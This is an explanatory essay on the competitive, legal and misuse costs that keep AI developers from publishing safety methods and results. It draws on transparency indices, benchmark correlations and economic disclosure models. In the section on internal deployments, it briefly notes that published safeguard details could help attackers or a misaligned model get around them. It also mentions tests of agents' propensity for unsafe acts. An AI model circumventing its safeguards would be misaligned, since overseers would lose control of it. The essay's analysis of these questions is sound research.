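# Competitive and misuse costs that deter AI developers from disclosing safety methods

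## What a safety disclosure gives away, and to whom

Companies that build large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release and add safeguards against harm. Many then publish some of what they found and did. Regulators, researchers and customers depend on those publications because they have few other ways to check a company's judgement that its model is safe enough to release. But an account of how a company tested its model and made it safe also partly reveals how it built the model, and competitors and people who want to get around the safeguards read it too. Developers point to both groups when they leave something out. Economists call the commercial loss a firm suffers when rivals learn from its disclosures a proprietary cost, and they have models that predict when this cost will keep a firm silent.

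### What developers publish

Developers disclose most of this information in four types of document. One is the system card, which accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. The card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers risks including bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and describes measures to reduce risk, such as having specialists attack the model to find its weak points.

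A safety framework is a standing policy for all of a company's advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point where a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

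In a risk report, a developer goes further than in a system card and argues, with evidence, for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose. Research papers explain a method in enough detail for others to use it. A framework is mostly promises, so it gives away little about any particular model. The results in system cards and risk reports give away more, as do the methods in papers.

### How a safety result carries other information

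Publishing the results of a dangerous-capability test can inform competitors as well as warn the public. METR notes that OpenAI found its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. From that result, competitors could also learn how far OpenAI's models had advanced in biology, and learn about a version of the system that no customer could try.

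A safety disclosure about training data can reveal what the data contains. A developer that explains how it filtered virology papers out of its training data also tells its rivals that it had a collection of scientific papers. Checking whether test scores are inflated can lead to similar disclosures. Before publishing GPT-4's results, OpenAI looked for test questions that the model might have seen in training. To report what it found, OpenAI had to disclose that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally ended up in the training data, and that it had deliberately included some practice problems from a well-known set of school mathematics questions. OpenAI otherwise withheld from its GPT-4 report how it had built the dataset.

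A comparison with an earlier model can give away computing power. OpenAI fitted the following curve to its smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's performance:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power spent on training, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The exponent b is negative, so error falls as computing rises. A rival who knows b and c, and sees the errors of an old model and a new one, can solve for the ratio between them:

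C₂/C₁ = ((L₂ − c)/(L₁ − c))^(1/b)

If b were −0.05 (an illustrative figure), a 10 percent fall in the removable part of the error would imply roughly eight times the computing power. This estimate would be too high if the company also improved its data or algorithms, since those changes reduce error too. OpenAI published its curves but scaled the axis so that GPT-4's computing power equalled 1, so readers could check the prediction without learning the absolute figure.

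Developers seldom publish these errors for their products, but they do publish test scores, and scores on many safety tests follow computing power closely. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability into one capability score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. Then they ranked the models by that score and by their results on various safety benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule), and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

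| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
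| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. They worried that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They did not have this concern about the weapons-knowledge tests, because more capable models do worse on them. But a competitor can infer a model's general ability just as well from a test with a correlation of −87.5 percent as from one with a correlation of 87.5 percent. The tests least open to safetywashing are therefore among those that reveal the most about a model's general ability.

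Newer measurements confirm the overlap, except on tests of refusal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability rankings more closely than they tracked one another. One bias test, which states that Maria and John often go to the gym and then asks who is strong, suggests why. The right answer is that the passage gives no way to tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or simply through poor reasoning. Refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, however, proved to be separate properties.

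The scoring rule also affects how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 20 models' results with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Accuracy averaged over the safe and the unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models they tried, which is a reason to be careful with correlations from small samples.

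The link between safety scores and general capability can nearly vanish when a test measures a model's inclinations rather than its knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how strongly models lean toward unsafe acts when they work as agents, and found that safety correlated at about 0.10 with the models' rank in a popular ranking of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high, yet Gemini showed one of the strongest leanings toward unsafe acts and Claude one of the weaker ones. The sycophancy result in the table shows that knowledge and inclination cannot be cleanly separated. Still, a company has a weaker competitive case for withholding its refusal rates than for withholding its biology scores.

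A published score also gives away very little if rivals can measure it themselves. Wang and colleagues ran all their tests through the ordinary access that developers sell to customers, and a rival can do the same with a public benchmark on the day a model comes out. The leak is serious when outsiders cannot run the test, which is the case for models still in development, versions without safeguards, and tests that the company keeps private.

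### Four costs of disclosure

Publishing safety information may hurt a developer in four ways. Rivals may copy it. People who want to misuse the model may learn from it. Critics, courts and regulators may react to it. Writing the document also takes staff time away from other work.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found signs of all four in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose. Two of the explanations came from the companies. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some information, and one company declined to take part because its team was too busy. The researchers inferred the other two, competition and lawsuits, and it is unsurprising that no company said it feared being sued. They suggest that companies keep quiet about their investment in computing because they consider it a competitive advantage.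 They also suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers, and that the copyright cases against several developers discourage them from describing their training data.

Only the loss from copying is a proprietary cost. Misuse cost, the harm caused when disclosed information helps someone use a model dangerously, falls mostly on people outside the company, so a company that considered only its own profits would give it too little weight. Criticism hurts the company itself. When outsiders call a company's secrecy pretextual, meaning that its stated reason isn't the real one, they usually suspect it of avoiding criticism. A company with a bad test result, for example, would much rather cite competition as its reason for secrecy than discuss the result.

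The costs are hard to separate because disclosing one piece of information can have several of them. A list of training data helps rivals choose their own data and helps copyright holders decide whom to sue. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, by the advocacy group ARI, examined seven models of the 2024 generation and found technical details such as architecture and training data especially scarce. It suggests that companies withhold these details both to protect a competitive advantage and to limit legal exposure, though nobody outside the companies can say how much each reason contributes.

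Proprietary cost takes two forms. In the first, the safety method is itself a commercial asset. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's alignment training, which followed the main training run, improved the model's factual accuracy and made it behave more as intended, and customers pay for both. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), the legal scholar Julius Hattingh gives a purer example, a hypothetical testing procedure that is new and very efficient but that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer would have to hide the whole procedure to protect it.

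In other cases the safety method has little commercial value, but disclosing it reveals something that does, as describing the virology filter would reveal the collection of papers behind it. The developer can often avoid this by leaving out the sensitive detail. It can describe how the filter recognises dangerous text without saying where the text came from, much as OpenAI published its scaling curves without the absolute computing power. A company that withholds a whole method because one detail is sensitive should be able to explain why it could not leave that detail out.

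### What counts as a trade secret

The law protects some of this information as trade secrets. According to Hattingh, almost any information can qualify if it is secret and its secrecy gives it commercial value, which would fall if a competitor obtained it. Information counts as secret if the public doesn't know it and the firm takes steps to keep it that way, such as using confidentiality agreements.

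Algorithms and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) easily meet this test. It may also cover training data, system prompts, the amount of computing power, business strategies, research ideas and the knowledge that an approach does not work. The fact that a developer is pursuing or has reached a particular capability can qualify too. This could include the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation on an unreleased model, which the public would want to know about.

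Information does not qualify as a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. A test result that would alarm regulators but teach competitors nothing arguably fails the requirement of commercial value. But often nobody decides whether something qualifies until someone argues it in court. Until then, Hattingh points out, firms have an incentive to treat anything that might be a trade secret as if it were one, including things they would rather hide for other reasons. Several laws on advanced AI let developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, which gives firms a way to act on that incentive.

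### From the GPT-4 report to the Transparency Index

In its March 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for not giving further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method.

OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item. The competitive reason fits all of them. The safety reason is harder to apply, since knowing a model's size does not obviously help anyone misuse it. The danger would have to come from other developers, who might use the information to build powerful models sooner or with less care. A version of this argument is reasonable, but it makes the safety reason nearly the same as the competitive one, because in both the harm comes from rivals catching up. Disclosing the dataset could also lead to copyright claims,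 which the sentence does not mention. OpenAI seems to have objected much less to confidential disclosure than to publication, since it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much other companies disclose. Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 items, from the sources of its training data to its protection for whistleblowers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition. That edition, from December 2025, covers thirteen companies and the main models they offered that May. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history. AI21 Labs scored 66, Amazon 39, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although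 both let anyone download their models.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test. The researchers replaced or rewrote all but nine of the 100 items and raised the standard for several. Fewer companies cooperated too. By Stanford CRFM's count, 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. But some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 and then stopped. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

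The overall scores hide a pattern that is more relevant to safety. The next table shows, for four areas, the share of items on which Wan and colleagues gave credit to a company.

| Company | Risks | Mitigations | Properties of training data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 20% | 40% | 0% | 11% |
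| DeepSeek | 20% | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all thirteen | 32% | 37% | 15% | 26% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but scored zero on computing power and on the properties of their training data, such as its size and make-up. On how they acquired the data, which the index scores separately, Anthropic scored 25 percent and OpenAI 8 percent. This pattern fits companies whose main worry is copying, and OpenAI divided its disclosures the same way in 2023. Fear of copying does not so easily explain xAI, which also scored zero on risks and mitigations. Eight of the thirteen companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these worked, and none released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat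 the evaluation.

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on how much a company cares about it, since pressures common to the whole industry cannot explain why one firm scores 95 and another 14. This has some merit, but the pressures differ between companies. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and Writer, also among the top three scorers, put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Developers disclose least about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, appear to have used the most of it. A company gives its rivals less by explaining how it built a cheap model than an expensive one. Some of the gap between IBM's and OpenAI's scores may therefore reflect how much each stood to lose, and the scores alone can't separate that from a difference in willingness to disclose.

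## The economic model of costly disclosure

Economic theory predicts that if disclosure cost nothing, nearly every firm would disclose what it knew about its own quality, good or bad. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey by one of the field's founders, traces the argument to papers by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom from 1980 and 1981. A buyer who knows that a seller is withholding information about a product will assume the information is bad and offer less. The seller then does better by revealing the truth, unless it is as bad as the buyer assumes.

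Economists call this process unraveling because those with the most favorable information disclose first and the others follow in turn. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students who can choose whether to reveal their grade averages. Suppose the averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. Others then assume a silent student has a 2.9, the mean of the silent group, so a student with a 3.5 gains by revealing. Once everyone above 2.9 has done so, the silent group's mean falls to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 now gain by revealing. The best student in any silent group is above its mean, so this continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain.

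The argument assumes that the audience knows the information exists and draws conclusions from silence, that the firm cannot lie, and that disclosure costs the firm nothing. Verrecchia dropped the last assumption in 1983.

### A fixed cost and the threshold it creates

In the model, many AI developers each have private evidence about their own safety work. The quality of a developer's evidence, x, is how highly an audience of customers, investors or regulators would value the developer after seeing the evidence. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Disclosing costs c, for instance because rivals copy the method, so a developer that discloses ends up with x − c. The audience can't tell silent developers apart, so it values each at the average quality of the silent group.

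If every developer below some level t stays silent, that average is t/2. A developer exactly at t must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

This t is the disclosure threshold. Developers above it disclose and developers below it don't.

| Cost of disclosing (c) | Threshold (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Value the audience puts on a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
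| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | None | 100% | 0.5 |

With a cost of 0.3, a developer at the threshold of 0.6 gets 0.3 whether it discloses or stays silent. With a cost of 0.5, even a developer with perfect evidence would get only 0.5 by disclosing, the same as by staying silent. Smith gives the general rule that nobody discloses once the cost reaches the difference between the best possible value and the average.

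The cost silences more developers than one might expect. When developers with decent evidence stay silent, the audience values silent developers more highly, which tempts developers with even better evidence to stay silent too. Those with the weakest evidence benefit most. At a cost of 0.3, a developer whose evidence rates 0.05 gets the same valuation as one at 0.55, and the audience overrates half of the silent developers. All of them can cite the cost without lying, since it is real and the same for everyone, but a developer at 0.05 would have wanted to stay silent even without it.

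The threshold does not depend on the simplified straight-line numbers. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015) goes through the 1983 model, in which values follow a bell curve, the manager's information is imprecise and investors may dislike risk. That model also has exactly one threshold for any positive cost, and the threshold rises with the cost. Some other distributions allow several thresholds, and Smith proves that every firm then does at least as well under a higher threshold as under a lower one. Firms in an industry that could settle into either openness or secrecy would therefore prefer secrecy.

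If developers had to decide before knowing how good their evidence would be, they would do best to agree never to disclose. Disclosure moves esteem from silent developers to those that disclose, and leaves average esteem unchanged. At a cost of 0.3, 40 percent of developers incur the cost, so the average loss is 0.12 per developer, with no gain to the group. Smith points out that the public may see this differently. If the cost arises because rivals learn something useful, the rivals gain, and others may too.

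Costs of this kind often fall over time. Zhu notes that Verrecchia used this to explain why firms delay some announcements. As the information loses its value to rivals, the threshold falls and the firm publishes. If the cost dropped from 0.3 to 0.1, the developers between 0.2 and 0.6 would start to disclose. Outsiders can use this as a rough check on a claim of competitive harm. A developer that fears copying has a good reason to withhold a method while it gives an advantage, but a much weaker one after rivals have moved on to something better.

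*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it hurts the firm more. Many safety evaluations are imprecise, so an audience will not conclude much from a missing one.

### When better methods cost more to disclose

A fixed cost is often unrealistic, since rivals gain more by copying a good method than a poor one. Suppose instead that the cost is proportional to quality, c = kx. A developer that discloses then gets (1 − k)x, while one that stays silent still gets t/2.

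In a silent group that runs from 0 to t, the best developer gets (1 − k)t by disclosing and the group's average, t/2, by staying silent. If k is below 1/2, disclosing always gives it more, so the best developer always leaves and the group unravels completely. With k = 0.4, for example, a developer with perfect evidence keeps 0.6 by disclosing, compared with 0.5 if everyone stays silent. Everyone above 0.83 discloses for the same reason, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.42. Then everyone above 0.69 discloses, and so on down to zero. If k is above 1/2, nobody discloses. With k = 0.6, the best developer would keep only 0.4, so it stays silent, and everyone below it has even less to gain.

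(There is a technical exception. Above 1/2, full disclosure could survive if the audience treated any silence as proof of zero quality. But it would collapse as soon as a few of the worst developers went quiet, because slightly better ones would then join them.)

The switch is this abrupt because a proportional cost is close to zero for developers with poor evidence, so it doesn't stop them from disclosing once the better developers have. Verrecchia's survey contains a fuller model with the same outcome, in which two firms compete and disclosure costs one of them more when its news is better. That firm discloses all its news because no fixed cost interrupts the unraveling, even though it would have preferred to commit to silence beforehand.

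Adding even a small fixed cost brings back the threshold. If disclosure costs c₀ + kx, with k below 1/2, the threshold is

t = c₀ / (1/2 − k)

With a fixed part of 0.1 and no proportional part, the threshold is 0.2, as before. If the proportional part, k, is 0.25, the threshold doubles to 0.4, and if k is 0.4, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody discloses. Fixed costs such as lawyers' time or a security review might be small compared with the value of a developer's secrets, but combined with the risk of copying, they can prevent disclosure entirely.

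The cost may also rise together with the chance that a developer has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, from 1985, asks why managers withhold facts that are no secret of commercial value. Smith teaches the best-known answer: the audience often doesn't know whether a silent manager has any information at all. Managers with bad news can then hide among those with none. Let p be the probability that a developer has evidence, and let c again be a fixed cost of disclosing it. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of developers that disclose works out as

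1 − cp − √(1 − p + c²p²)

Both p and c may grow with the size s of a developer's research programme, because a developer that does more research is more likely to have found something, and what it finds is more likely to be worth copying. If p = s and c = s/2, the share that discloses is about 12 percent when s is 0.3, 16 percent at 0.6 and 8 percent at 0.9, and it falls to zero at 1. Comparing small programmes with medium ones would suggest that research makes developers more open, while comparing medium with large ones would suggest the opposite. So the secrecy of the biggest developers doesn't by itself show that they care less about openness than smaller ones do, or that their secrets are worth as much as they claim.

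### Pretext, and what a penalty does to it

In the models so far, the audience knows what disclosure costs the developer. In practice, the audience usually has to rely on the developer's own account, so a developer with poor results can claim to be protecting a trade secret.

Suppose that a share q of developers have secrets so valuable that they would never disclose, however good their evidence. The others lose nothing by disclosing. Quality spreads evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and outsiders can't tell which group a silent developer belongs to. The developers with real secrets have an average quality of 1/2. Those without secrets stay silent only if their evidence is below some level t, so their silent members average t/2. The value that the audience puts on silence is the average over everyone who is silent:

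A = (q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2) / (q + (1 − q)t)

A developer without secrets discloses if its quality is above A, so at the threshold t = A. Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q)

Dye's model without a disclosure cost leads to the same formula, where q is the share of managers who have no information. In both cases, some silence is honest, which makes dishonest silence harder to detect.

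With q = 0.25, the threshold is 1/3. Developers without secrets make up three quarters of the total, and a third of them stay silent, which is 25 percent of all developers. Another 25 percent are silent because they have real secrets, so half of the silent developers are using secrecy as a pretext.

In general, if a share q of developers have real secrets, a share √q stay silent, and a fraction 1 − √q of the silent developers are pretending to have secrets. If 4 percent had real secrets, 20 percent would be silent, and four fifths of those would be pretending. As real secrets become rarer, fewer developers stay silent, but each claim of secrecy also becomes less believable.

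Developers with real secrets are undervalued as a result. Their average quality is 0.5, but with q = 0.25 the audience values them at 0.33, the same as the pretenders, whose average quality is 0.17. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, finds the same transfer when costs vary continuously from firm to firm. Firms with low costs disclose less than they would if outsiders knew their costs, and they gain value at the expense of firms with high costs. A developer with genuine secrets therefore has a commercial reason to want someone to check secrecy claims, including its own.

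The model can also include a penalty for false claims. If a developer that pretends to have a secret expects to lose f (for example, 0.1 if it has a one in ten chance of a penalty worth 1), it will pretend only if its quality is below A − f. The threshold condition then becomes t = A − f. For q = 0.25, this gives the following results.

| Expected penalty (f) | Threshold for developers without secrets (t) | Pretextual share of silence | Value the audience puts on silence (A) |
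|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 42% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0 | None | 0.50 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of AI developers' secrecy claims are genuine. In the model, a modest penalty achieves only a modest improvement because each developer that stops pretending improves the reputation of those that stay silent, which raises the reward for continuing to pretend. Removing pretext entirely takes an expected penalty of 0.5, because silence is worth 0.5 when no one is pretending. If investigators caught one false claim in ten, the penalty for each one caught would have to be 5, or five times the value of a perfect reputation.

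The calculation also assumes that a developer must give a reason for withholding information. A developer that leaves something out without explanation makes no claim that anyone could disprove. Even when a developer does give a reason, the penalty has no effect unless someone with access to the withheld material checks the stated reason. Outside reviewers have done this for some AI developers, and regulators have done it for some older industries.

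Repeated disclosure decisions can weaken pretext even when there is no penalty. Bird extends the model to two periods and finds that firms with low costs generally disclose more than they would if each period stood alone, because disclosing now suggests to investors that their costs are low. Firms with high costs disclose less. If costs vary a great deal but are low on average, and firms are more impatient than the market, every firm discloses. However, disclosing once partly commits a firm to disclosing again, because investors conclude that its costs are low and judge it more harshly if it later withholds information. This may make developers reluctant to start publishing a kind of test result if they might want to withhold the next one.

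### Where the cost comes from

The discussion above takes the cost of disclosure as given. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. This definition covers more than losses to rivals. A test result that led customers to sue would count, even if competitors learned nothing from it. An embarrassing result could therefore be proprietary in Dye's sense even though it would be hard to classify legally as a trade secret.

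According to Verrecchia's survey, Dye also showed that a firm may withhold harmless information when it is related to information that would be costly to disclose, because an audience could use the first to work out part of the second. A developer might keep quiet about a virology filter for this reason.

Other economists have derived the cost from competition. They usually start with the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In Verrecchia's version, one firm knows how strong demand will be and its rival doesn't. Suppose the price equals the strength of demand minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. The rival expects demand of 9, but the informed firm knows it will be 12. If the informed firm reveals this, both firms produce 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If it keeps quiet and the rival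 goes on expecting 9, the rival produces only 3 units, and the informed firm produces 4.5 at a price of 4.5 and earns 20.25. Disclosure therefore costs the informed firm 4.25, about a fifth of what it would earn by keeping quiet.

The cost of disclosure can also be negative. If demand were only 6, the firm would earn 4 by revealing it and 2.25 by hiding it, because the rival would produce less if it knew demand was low.

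Cheynel and Ziv (2020) use a Cournot model in *On Market Concentration and Disclosure* to work out how the cost of disclosure depends on the market. The cost rises with the number of competitors, how easily customers can substitute one product for another, overall uncertainty and production costs. In a sufficiently competitive market, their model behaves much like the simple threshold model. Companies that build the most advanced AI models face several strong rivals with similar products and spend heavily on development under great uncertainty, so their cost of disclosure should be high according to Cheynel and Ziv's model.

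But the direction of these effects depends on how firms compete. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) compared the Cournot model with the Bertrand model, in which firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy. Smith summarises what two such firms would choose if each had to commit to a disclosure policy in advance.

| Type of information | Firms set quantities (Cournot) | Firms set prices (Bertrand) |
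|---|---|---|
| Strength of demand | Withhold | Disclose |
| The firm's own production costs | Disclose | Withhold |

Low production costs show why the results reverse. When firms set quantities, a rival that learns a firm has low costs expects that firm to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output. When firms set prices, the rival expects a low price and lowers its own to match. AI developers do some of each, since they arrange for computing capacity long in advance but can change their prices at any time. Verrecchia warns that results in this literature are highly sensitive to such assumptions. Even the effect of competition is in dispute. Competition encourages disclosure in some models of firms that might enter a market, but discourages it in some models of firms already in the market.

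For safety methods, a simple fixed cost may be a better guide than these elaborate models. Smith suggests that a fixed cost is reasonable when the information directly helps a rival's strategy or technology, without telling it how much to produce. A training method that stops a model from giving dangerous answers is information of this kind. News of an advance in capability can instead discourage rivals, in which case the developer gains by announcing it. This may be one reason companies are more willing to publish impressive scores than the methods behind them.

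### How well the model fits AI safety

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines which disclosures about models that companies use for their own research and engineering would hurt developers, and how. Figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. Descriptions of how it uses the models could show its working methods. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend), get around them. Admitting that models work with little human oversight could attract criticism.

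Only some of these costs belong in c. Harm from criticism mostly reflects poor evidence, which the model already represents as a low x. A developer that counts criticism as a cost of disclosure is in effect admitting that it would rather not reveal bad results. Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of the other costs by publishing summaries, delaying publication briefly, or giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. They concede that summaries can't fully remove the reputational worry, because the regulators and outsiders may also dislike what they see.

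In the model, a summary is valuable because it lowers c, the cost of disclosure. If leaving out the sensitive details cut c from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of developers that stay silent would fall from 60 to 20 percent. But the summary must still contain enough information for the audience to judge quality, and a developer can leave that information out too.

Misuse fits the model less well, because the developer bears little of the harm. Suppose disclosure costs a developer 0.1 and does harm worth 0.3 to outsiders. The developer will disclose if its evidence is better than 0.2. If it also had to bear the harm to outsiders, its cost would be 0.4 and it would disclose only above 0.8. A purely selfish developer therefore publishes too much dangerous information. When a developer says it is withholding something to prevent misuse, it either cares about more than profit, expects misuse to hurt it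 through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, or has another reason.

The misuse cost also depends on what attackers could discover without help. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes software flaws easy to find, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from experience in computer security that relying on secrecy will not protect AI systems. These arguments are more convincing for flaws that a developer can fix than for dangerous knowledge, which nobody can take back once it is public.

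With safety methods, developers make the opposite error and disclose too little. If a rival adopts a better way to stop its model from helping with an attack, the public is safer, but the developer that invented the method receives little of that benefit. At a private cost of 0.3, developers below 0.6 stay silent even if publication would bring the public a benefit of 0.5. The developer's loss is also partly the rival's gain, so the loss to society is smaller than c. The developer may also gain from a rival's improved safety, since a serious accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may improve their own practices when a competitor publicly demonstrates better ones. A developer that considered all these effects would assign a much lower cost to sharing a safety method than to sharing one that only makes models more capable.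 The hard cases are the many methods that improve both safety and capability.

Unraveling also requires the audience to notice when a developer stays silent. Outsiders often don't know that a developer has run a particular test, and for a model used only inside the company, they may not know that the model exists. In either case, the developer loses almost nothing by staying silent. Laws that require a company to say which tests it has run could therefore have an effect even if they let it withhold some results, because the audience would know which results were missing.

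Standard disclosure models also fail to account for how often managers issue unfavourable forecasts, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Managers probably do so because they fear lawsuits over concealment and want a reputation for candour. AI developers publish unfavourable results too, as OpenAI did with its deep research system. A model that assumes firms care only about how highly others value them today will underestimate how much they disclose.

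Dye noted in 1986 that his results depend on managers being able to make announcements that others can verify, and the threshold models share this assumption. The most serious mismatch with AI is that much safety information can't be verified. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they can't confirm what a company did during training.

Economists use a different model, called cheap talk, for statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. In the version in Verrecchia's survey, a firm knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants its audience to believe a figure that is higher by a fixed amount b. The audience knows this and discounts what it hears. If b is 0.1, the firm can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The audience wouldn't believe a more exact statement, because the firm would be tempted to exaggerate. If b is 0.25 or more,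 the firm can't credibly convey anything.

Verrecchia remarks that this matches how managers often behave, commenting on everything but vaguely. A developer that simply wants to look as safe as possible is in a worse position than the firm in the example, because the audience would expect the same reassuring words whatever the truth was. Neither its rivals nor anyone else would learn much from a vague assurance. To be believed, the developer has to let someone check its claims. Anthropic did this when it gave METR internal materials and answered METR's questions about a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Such an arrangement can make a claim more credible without revealing the details to competitors.

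## Google DeepMind's publication rules and unpublished safety research

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The reporters, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

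Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers need several approvals before publishing anything. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that made Gemini, Google's main model, look worse than rivals such as GPT-4 in ability or safety.

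Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A current employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind disputed this and said the company routinely publishes such work after giving the affected firm a chance to fix the flaw.

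DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It thus acknowledged the competitive motive but did not address the reports about unflattering results. Still, those reports come from a few unnamed people, and nobody has said how many papers the company stopped or how many concerned safety. In the same month, DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of very advanced AI.

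### Telling the two motives apart

If the scientists are right, one review process protected DeepMind from both copying and embarrassment. An outsider who knows only that a paper was never published can't tell which motive was behind the decision. But the two motives would lead to different decisions about some kinds of paper.

| Paper | If reviewers feared only copying | If reviewers feared only embarrassment |
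|---|---|---|
| A new training method that improves Gemini | Withhold | Publish |
| A test on publicly available models that Gemini loses to GPT-4 | Publish | Withhold |
| The same test, but Gemini wins | Publish | Publish |
| A serious flaw in Gemini, with the method that fixed it | Withhold | Withhold |
| A flaw in ChatGPT | Publish | Publish |

The tests on public models are the most informative because OpenAI can run them itself, so fear of copying could not explain why DeepMind published favorable results and withheld unfavorable ones, if it did so. If DeepMind did block the ChatGPT paper, that fits neither motive and suggests a third, avoiding a quarrel with a competitor.

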